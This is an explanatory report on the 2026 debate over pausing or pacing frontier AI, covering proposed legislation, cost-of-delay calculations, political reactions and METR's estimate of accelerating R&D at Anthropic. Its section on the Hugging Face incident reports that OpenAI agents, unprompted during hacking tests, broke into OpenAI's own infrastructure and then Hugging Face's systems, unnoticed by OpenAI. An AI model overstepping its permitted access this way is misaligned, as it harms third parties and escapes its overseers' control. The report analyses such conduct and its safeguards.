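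The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Taken literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar also says the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Amodei's waiting period would only slow AI's development of new AI. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

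The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This is a much weaker condition than showing that AI is safe. An administration could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and writing lenient rules, or extend it by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and the rules would determine how much evidence of safety they had to provide.

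Employees at several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill is still in committee. If Congress passed it, it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

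### When restraint buys useful time

Carlsmith wants governments and companies to be able to halt development if necessary, but he doesn't think a longer halt is always better. Even during a perfectly enforced halt, people die of causes that a safe superintelligence might have prevented, and civilisation remains exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Suppose superintelligence built now has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, a year's delay lowers that probability by *d*, and the risk of catastrophe from everything else during that year is *b*. If safe superintelligence would remove the other risks, waiting a year is worthwhile when (1 − *b*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*, or roughly when *d* > *b*(1 − *p*).

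Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If *p* is 10%, a year's delay has to lower the danger from AI by about 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today, and by 0.09 points to improve humanity's chance of survival. He expects each of the first few years of delay to lower the danger by well over both amounts, because researchers would make the easiest safety improvements first.

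A halt lasting decades is harder to justify. Over 30 years, the two background risks grow to about 20% and 3%. A 30-year halt that cut the danger from AI from 10% to zero would therefore leave people alive today worse off, but it would improve humanity's chance of survival. If the danger started at 50%, the halt would be worthwhile by both measures. So the case for a very long halt depends on either a high estimate of the danger or a lot of concern for future generations. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, counts only people alive now and generally favours a delay of a few years at most.

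The same reasoning counts against the strictest versions of the burden of proof. Carlsmith notes that some advocates would continue a halt until there was a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement. But once another year of research lowers the danger from AI by less than that year's background risk, waiting for more certainty increases the total risk.

Some AI development would also continue during a real halt. Carlsmith calculates that if a leading developer paused while algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. He thinks controls on chips could work for at least a few years, but doubts that anyone could enforce a halt for decades. That is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to use the time to enhance human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve alignment.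 Carlsmith expects such enhancement to take more than a decade if it depends on improving biological brains.

Restarting development safely is also hard. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. An international body would have staff from rival countries, so a US company that submitted a detailed safety case might in effect give its methods to China. A single shared project would avoid this, and Scher and colleagues include one among their possible conditions for lifting the halt. But such a project could concentrate power, which is Carlsmith's greatest worry about how restraint could backfire. He also worries that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states, and that a badly run halt would provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

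Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a good answer to the general charge that a halt concentrates power, but a less convincing defence of the shared project, which could leave two governments in control of the most powerful AI.

### Is a halt feasible?

Amodei objects that a halt is infeasible and would forgo AI's benefits. Some benefits would be lost, but fewer than this suggests, because people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones under the draft treaty. They would lose what more capable general-purpose systems would have added, and Carlsmith's calculation suggests that this is worth giving up for at least a few years if the danger is anywhere near 10%.

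The better objection to a halt is feasibility. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A halt therefore achieves little until other countries join, whereas one country can start pacing on its own and learn from doing it. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty isn't politically possible yet. They propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, so the early steps would resemble those of pacing.

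Carlsmith thinks people give up on cooperation too quickly. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to race should race too. If it expects its rival to hold back, racing gives it a 50% chance of a world it leads, while holding back gives it a 90% chance of a shared one. It should hold back if it values the shared world at least 56% as much. Mutual restraint can then last because neither side gains by breaking it, but only if both governments believe the danger is real.

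Scher and colleagues also disagree with Carlsmith about whether to rely on AI for safety work. They doubt that AI can do it, since a system weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, and one strong enough to solve it may not be safe to rely on. Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that developers can build systems that are both safe and useful enough, and Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents on a safety problem gives his view limited support. He would therefore let AI-assisted safety research continue during a halt, and have developers make a new case for safety at each level of capability.

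## The case against deliberate slowing

Some opponents of a slowdown think the danger from AI is small, or too uncertain to justify restrictions. Others accept the danger but expect slowing to increase it, because a less careful rival would take the lead or because safety research would slow down too. More evidence of danger might persuade the first group, but it wouldn't answer the second group's objection.

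*AI as Normal Technology*, written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes the first group's most developed case. They expect AI to transform the world roughly as electricity did, over decades and with people still in control. The second group includes politicians who want some safety rules but fear China more than they fear a fast pace.

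### The cost of delay

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay will lead to the deaths of people whom AI would have saved, and to the loss of a lot of wealth.

Whether delay is worth that loss depends on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so a one-year delay loses 20 million lives if AI turns out well. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the delay, then waiting saves an expected 0.1 × *p* × 8 billion lives and loses an expected (1 − *p*) × 20 million.

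| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Expected lives saved by waiting | Expected lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | 20 million |
| 1% | 8 million | 20 million |
| 10% | 80 million | 18 million |
| 25% | 200 million | 15 million |

The two sides balance when *p* is about 2.4%. Someone who puts the danger at 1% should therefore oppose the delay, and someone who accepts Amodei's 10–25% should support it. The assumption about safety work matters just as much. If the year removed only a hundredth of the danger, the balance point would rise to about 20%. (Counting future generations would lower it a great deal, as in Carlsmith's calculation.)

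Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this one. They argue that there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and no precise model either, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The table partly supports them, since raising the estimate from 0.1% to 10% reverses the answer. Amodei, in his November essay, objects instead to treating the danger as a fixed probability, because its size depends on how developers build AI.

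But a government that refuses to estimate the danger must still choose whether to slow development, and letting it run at full speed also relies on a judgement that the danger is low. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the two choices aren't symmetrical, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument is about legitimacy, so it would still apply if waiting were expected to save more lives.

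The best reply to the argument from delay is that slowing the frontier by a year needn't delay the benefits by a year. People could keep using existing models, and *Data-centre slowdown*, a column in Mint, observes that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that few of them can use the newest capabilities fully. Narayanan similarly says in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that there are many bottlenecks between a more capable model and its effects on the world. If he is right, existing models could supply years of further benefits, and slowing the frontier would sacrifice much less than the illustration assumes. People who expect AI to do science quickly and largely by itself would expect to lose the most from delay, but they also have the most reason to worry about losing control of AI.

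### Losing the lead to a rival

People lose the most from delay when every country slows down. If only one does, its rivals can still supply many of AI's benefits, but they can also take the lead. The US government's response to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 was mostly about this.

On Sunday, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he accepted that the government could "put guardrails" on AI but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". On Monday he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes another post from that day, in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity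 a "HOAX". Trump also argues that slowing would lose the race, and that argument doesn't depend on his denial of the danger.

Vice President Vance was more measured. He said there were "obviously risks to AI" but felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* reports that he didn't endorse a pause. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would deal with the risks and keep the country ahead of China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to stop pretending they needed anyone's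 permission.

The administration has since accepted some oversight, though it doesn't require AI companies to slow down. *A reality check on AI boom*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, says that Trump had the heads of these companies accept responsibility for safety and agree to internal controls and external audits.

China's government also criticized the essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on Monday that "fearmongering" and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. A day earlier, the state-run newspaper Global Times had dismissed the essay as an attempt to contain China and "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Some Western coverage attributes the "playbook" phrase to Beijing or to Xi Jinping, but it was the newspaper's. The accusation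 has some basis, since Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

Those controls are Amodei's answer to the objection about losing the lead, since they would let American companies slow down without China passing them. But they also make global pacing, the last step of his plan, harder to achieve. That step requires China's cooperation, and Chinese leaders have little reason to join a slowdown that comes with measures to keep them behind.

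The Mint column questions whether winning the race means much. The first company to build a fully self-improving model might gain only a month or two before others copied or leapfrogged it, and Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind the best American ones. This is a good reply to the idea that the winner takes everything. But the six-month lag estimated in the draft treaty also limits how long the United States can pause alone without losing its lead.

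The risk of losing the American lead over China is a serious objection to a long American slowdown but a weak one to a delay of weeks. The objection mostly disappears if China slows down too, although each side would still worry that the other was cheating.

### Rules that protect the largest companies

Vance didn't say what he thought the companies hoped to gain from regulation. Many people suspect that rules written around the largest companies would protect them from competitors, because audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a much larger share of its revenue. Anthropic has a position to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just made a profit two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

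Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. He supports regulation and thinks an unrestrained race is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Trump's worry is nearly the opposite of Vance's. In his "HOAX" post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Opponents of slowing have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips, argued for going "as fast as you can" at a San Francisco conference that month, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

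Narayanan and Kapoor add a safety argument to the commercial one. If licensing leaves only a few companies with powerful models, many applications will depend on the same model, and an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when most computers ran it. Concentration would also limit the deep access that safety research needs to those companies' own researchers.

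Amodei replies that small companies should be exempt. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks for lighter rules for companies that aren't working at the frontier. This helps a start-up that builds small models, but a start-up that wants to challenge Anthropic would face the full duties just as it began to compete.

A better reply is that limits on speed tend to hurt the leaders most. If a company must wait 90 days before using a model that advances the frontier, its followers get 90 days to close the gap. A licence with high fixed costs has the opposite effect, so the objection counts much more against expensive licensing than against slowing itself. The objection would also apply to a worldwide scheme, perhaps with more force, since no competitor could escape a badly written rule by moving abroad.

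### Learning safety by building AI

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that inventors improve a technology by seeing how people use it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about 20 years to develop because the company has to test each stage on real roads. If making AI safe is more like driving than chess, developers can learn how to do it only from models that people use, so slowing the models would also slow that learning.

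Amodei says that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, and his opponents can say the same of today's models. The dangerous models of 2028 may differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, in which case researchers can learn about them only by building them. More capable models are also better tools for safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that progress in AI improves methods for detecting deception, and that Google has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software more effectively.

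How much researchers learn per year, the basis of this argument, matters less than how much they learn before the next, more dangerous model arrives. Suppose they need a year to learn everything useful from a model, and learn at a steady rate. If a new model arrives every four months, they learn only a third of what they could from each one, but if one arrives every year, they learn all of it. They learn the same amount per year in both cases, but with yearly releases they learn three times as much for each step up in capability.

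In practice the easiest lessons probably come first, so slowing would reduce what researchers learn each year. It would still increase what they learn at each level of capability, as long as they still had more to learn from the current model. The argument is therefore weak against pacing, under which new models keep coming and people keep using the old ones. It is much stronger against a halt lasting decades, whether in one country or all of them, because researchers might learn all they can from the existing models and have no newer ones to study.

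Another problem with slowing unilaterally is that the most careful developers might be the ones who do it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes him at more length. Benton resigned to hold AI companies accountable, so he evidently didn't think this concern was a good enough reason to stay.

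### Progress released in a jump

A limit on training doesn't stop everything that makes AI more capable. Researchers may keep finding better algorithms, and companies may keep buying chips. When the limit ends, someone can use all the new algorithms and chips at once.

The draft treaty cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, the first training run after a two-year pause could achieve what would have taken nine times as much computing power before the pause, or 18 times as much if companies had doubled their supply of chips in the meantime. Developers would skip the intermediate models, which might have revealed a new kind of misbehaviour while it was still manageable.

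In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat rules that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They add that if society had relied on such rules and neglected its other defences, the damage would be greater when the rules eventually failed.

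A jump probably wouldn't take AI beyond the level it would have reached without the slowdown. AI would get there later but more suddenly, so people would have less warning and less practice. Regulators could reduce this problem by lifting a limit in stages, for example by letting each new training run be only modestly larger than the last, after adjusting for better algorithms. The draft treaty goes further and restricts research on the algorithms themselves, which would greatly limit scientific freedom.

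Less unused progress builds up under continuous pacing than during a pause, so this objection applies mainly to a pause that ends on a fixed date, like the six-month one that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. It also applies to a worldwide pause, because if the treaty collapsed, nobody could lift its limits in stages, and the first country to leave would have a strong reason to use its accumulated progress quickly.

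### Building resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They object to relying on the model for protection because it often has no information about how its output will be used. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or someone planning a phishing attack. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work against phishing regardless of who or what wrote the message. In biology, they would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials than limit the knowledge built into models.

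The history of the internet gives this case some support. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, automating their testing and getting better at patching, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems best.

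In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI's dangers are unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their May essay that keeping powerful AI from spreading would gain a few months at most, because the techniques are well known and freely available models soon catch up. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict those models too, and perhaps researchers' movements and publications. This counts against a worldwide slowdown as well as a national one, since a worldwide limit would need such controls everywhere.

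Most of this concerns people who misuse AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are more dismissive of the risk that AI will act against its developers' wishes. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Astronomers were in a similar position in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and then ruled out an impact with better measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system that took orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

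The Hugging Face attack counts against that argument, because nobody had given OpenAI's models an important job before they escaped from their test environment. However, in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Oleksandr Yaremchuk of Manifold Security says that the agents ran for days through an unmonitored system, using credentials that nobody had changed, and that the victim noticed before OpenAI did. Ordinary security might well have stopped them. The incident supports the case for resilience, but it gives little reason to rely on companies to test AI in harmless settings first.

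Resilience may not be enough if AI becomes far more capable than the attackers the defences were designed to stop. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models that overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this. An August 2026 essay on their reading list, *At a glance*, offers two case studies as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they could be wrong. They identify a group of measures, including the open release of models, that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

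The other difficulty is that resilience takes time and money. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many agencies and businesses would have to act together, that the US government isn't good at this, and that its record so far is underwhelming. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Heath Mullins of the security company ExtraHop told TechRadar that organisations haven't had time to build defences against attacks at machine speed, and that a slowdown would give them some. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare. Even a few months would help a hospital that was ready to use them to patch its systems.

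## Whether capability is outrunning safety, and what extra time would buy

Amodei's case for pacing starts from the claim that AI has recently sped up because models do more of the work of building their successors. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined that claim at his company, Anthropic. It studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November.

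### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and the team wasn't unanimous, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

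According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and read internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

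Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

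The estimate also depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that an earlier estimate without the newest models was about 1.7.

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had similarly suggested of Mythos Preview that the pace might fall back once computing power returned to its usual trend. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from every developer, perhaps because Anthropic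 was partly catching up with its rivals.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the confidential evidence made METR take the higher figure more seriously. That is a reason to lean towards two, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. The timing also fits AI's involvement, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unattended for hours. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. The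 company's staff don't agree on AI's share. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's view on training compute, because money also buys staff, data and experiments, but it makes the 80% estimate look very rough.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say where the removals mattered, and it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He has a point, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would make it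 harder to slow down. But without the details, people outside the company can't judge the most important number in the debate for themselves.

Anthropic's public account was also less alarming than its private one. In August it publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a factor of two, meaning two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

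Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since told investors in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed that threshold. By that point, the company had planned to make its AI much harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development. In the filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. If those safeguards aren't ready, capability has outrun safety by Anthropic's own standard.

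### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks badly misrepresent what AI can do. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on the work their own researchers give to AI. An AI agent's ability is often described by the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Naam puts this at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

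The size of the gap doesn't contradict METR, because an agent can be much less able than a benchmark suggests and still be improving twice as fast as before. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published any in comparable detail. His evidence of slow growth weakens the forecasts more than the size of the gap does, but it depends on requiring 80% success.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed had risen from 23% in March to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. An agent that fails half the time is still useful if a researcher can easily spot and discard the failures. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved. If they now give agents harder work, the success rates understate the progress.

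OpenAI's data suggest a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says the models OpenAI tracked have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, although the comparison probably understates any acceleration because the two periods overlap. Staff also told OpenAI that the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. So AI seems to explain less of the recent progress at OpenAI than METR thinks it explains at Anthropic.

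The largest reported gains from AI come from staff's own estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing. Even accurate answers wouldn't mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

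OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of the team's computing power. A team willing to give up 40% of its people values its agents about as much as having two-thirds more people. The answers are still opinions, but this is a better question because it requires people to think about what the agents would replace.

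The evidence supports Amodei's claim quite well for Anthropic and for tasks that someone can grade, but it is much weaker for open-ended work and the rest of the industry. Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR found that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests had hardly accelerated, in a year when AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

None of these numbers measures safety understanding. The research outputs OpenAI lists are lines of code, experiments and its capability index. OpenAI also reports that recorded work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, faster than most other work and much more than its index sped up. But this figure measures effort and doesn't show how much better OpenAI can now predict what its models will do. The best evidence on that is a case in which OpenAI failed to predict its models'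 behavior.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Some of the tasks were impossible with the information the agents had. They exchanged messages about what was missing and reasoned that it might be on an outside website, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody had asked them to attack OpenAI or Hugging Face, but they broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, apparently didn't find what they needed, and on 9 July broke into Hugging Face, where they reached a live database.

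Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to the police. OpenAI apparently didn't realise until then that its agents had hacked another company, and acknowledged it on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

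Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and asked METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

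Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, as the investigation went on, Hugging Face corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and softened its language about whether the agents had been looking for an answer key. The agents' exact motive is therefore less certain than some early reports implied.

Supporters of pacing see the incident as a failure of understanding. OpenAI didn't expect its agents to cooperate in attacks that nobody had requested, and it didn't notice when they did. If developers can't predict this in today's models, they have little reason to trust their predictions about stronger ones. Dubach puts more weight on permissions, monitoring and the way OpenAI set up the test. On that view, OpenAI gave agents with strong hacking skills an impossible task in a poorly secured environment and failed to monitor them, which any good security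 team could have warned against.

Both accounts are partly right. Poor security explains why the attack succeeded and why it lasted so long, but not why the agents attempted it. Better security would have protected Hugging Face, but the models would still have had the same tendency to attempt it. The smaller incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google make it less likely that OpenAI was unusually careless, though several companies in a hurry may all be careless in the same way.

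These explanations call for different remedies. A government could immediately require better security and closer monitoring without limiting the pace of AI. Finding out why agents behave like this, and how to train them not to, requires research, and nobody knows how long that will take.

### What an extra year would buy

How much time a slowdown gains depends on how fast AI is advancing now. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is two years away at the 2024–25 pace, and a slowdown would return developers to that pace.

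| Current pace, compared with 2024–25 | Time left at the current pace | Time gained by returning to the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 16 months |

On these assumptions and METR's central estimate, companies would have to halve their present pace to gain the year that Amodei wants. Halving it would gain them more than a year if progress would otherwise keep accelerating. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

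An extra year would do least for operational care, such as isolating test systems, limiting what agents can reach, and watching what they do. This work mainly needs staff and computing power. Hugging Face listed several improvements in the same notice that disclosed the breach, a week after the attack. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford that expense. Companies may need to pause for a few weeks to put safeguards in place, but after that the obstacle is their willingness to pay.

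The case for more time is much stronger for outside testing. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the assessment date. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. The two and a half people on the review were a tiny team for the job, and more evaluators would shorten the delay. But they couldn't do all the work at once, because what evaluators learn from one set of data determines what they need to ask for next.

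Outside testing has developed quickly. In November 2025, METR (2025) was still planning regular assessments of whole companies. By February 2026 it was running a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and by August it was inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. At that rate, another year could greatly improve what evaluators can do. That year would help even more if new models arrived slowly enough for evaluators to finish testing one before the next replaced it.

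AI may not speed up testing as much as it speeds up other research. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 29% of those that involved building environments in which to train and evaluate models. People still have to do much of the work of designing a good test. (Capability research needs such environments too, so this bottleneck slows both sides.)

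Alignment research needs people with good ideas, computing power for experiments, and models that misbehave in ways worth studying. More computing power can replace a lot of calendar time when progress on a problem can be scored, as in Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents on the supervision problem. It helps much less when researchers must first work out what to measure. OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all of the main ideas in their recent work, although AI helped carry them out. If human ideas are the bottleneck, slowing capability, unlike buying more chips, gives researchers more time with each new model.

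No one has a good estimate of how much alignment progress a year would bring. OpenAI admitted in September that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei's belief that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger is plausible, but he doesn't base it on any measured rate of progress.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers can do a lot of this work on existing models if they have access to the weights and enough computing power. But a finding about one model may not hold for the next, so each release gives them more to recheck. Slower releases would reduce this rechecking even if the research went no faster.

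Some safety research has to wait for stronger models, so extra time at today's level of capability is worth little once researchers have learned what they can from current models. Researchers don't appear to be close to that point. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered one episode at one company, and it came out on 26 August, nearly seven weeks after the attack.

Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how AI should be used. That depends almost entirely on having enough time, since more computing power doesn't help a legislature reach agreement. AI companies have the least control over this use of extra time, because they can give their safety teams another year and more chips but can't make Congress spend that year deciding on AI policy.

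## How to measure capability for a limit

If governments or companies want to gain time by limiting capability, they need a number that outsiders can check and developers can't easily manipulate. They could use the computing power used to train a model, the model's pretraining loss, or its score on an index of benchmarks. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures that companies normally keep secret, and their senior scientists disagreed about how far a limit should rely on loss.

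### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. An inspector can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the time they run. Unlike loss or an index score, training compute is something the developer knows roughly before training starts, so a regulator can refuse permission for a run that would be too large.

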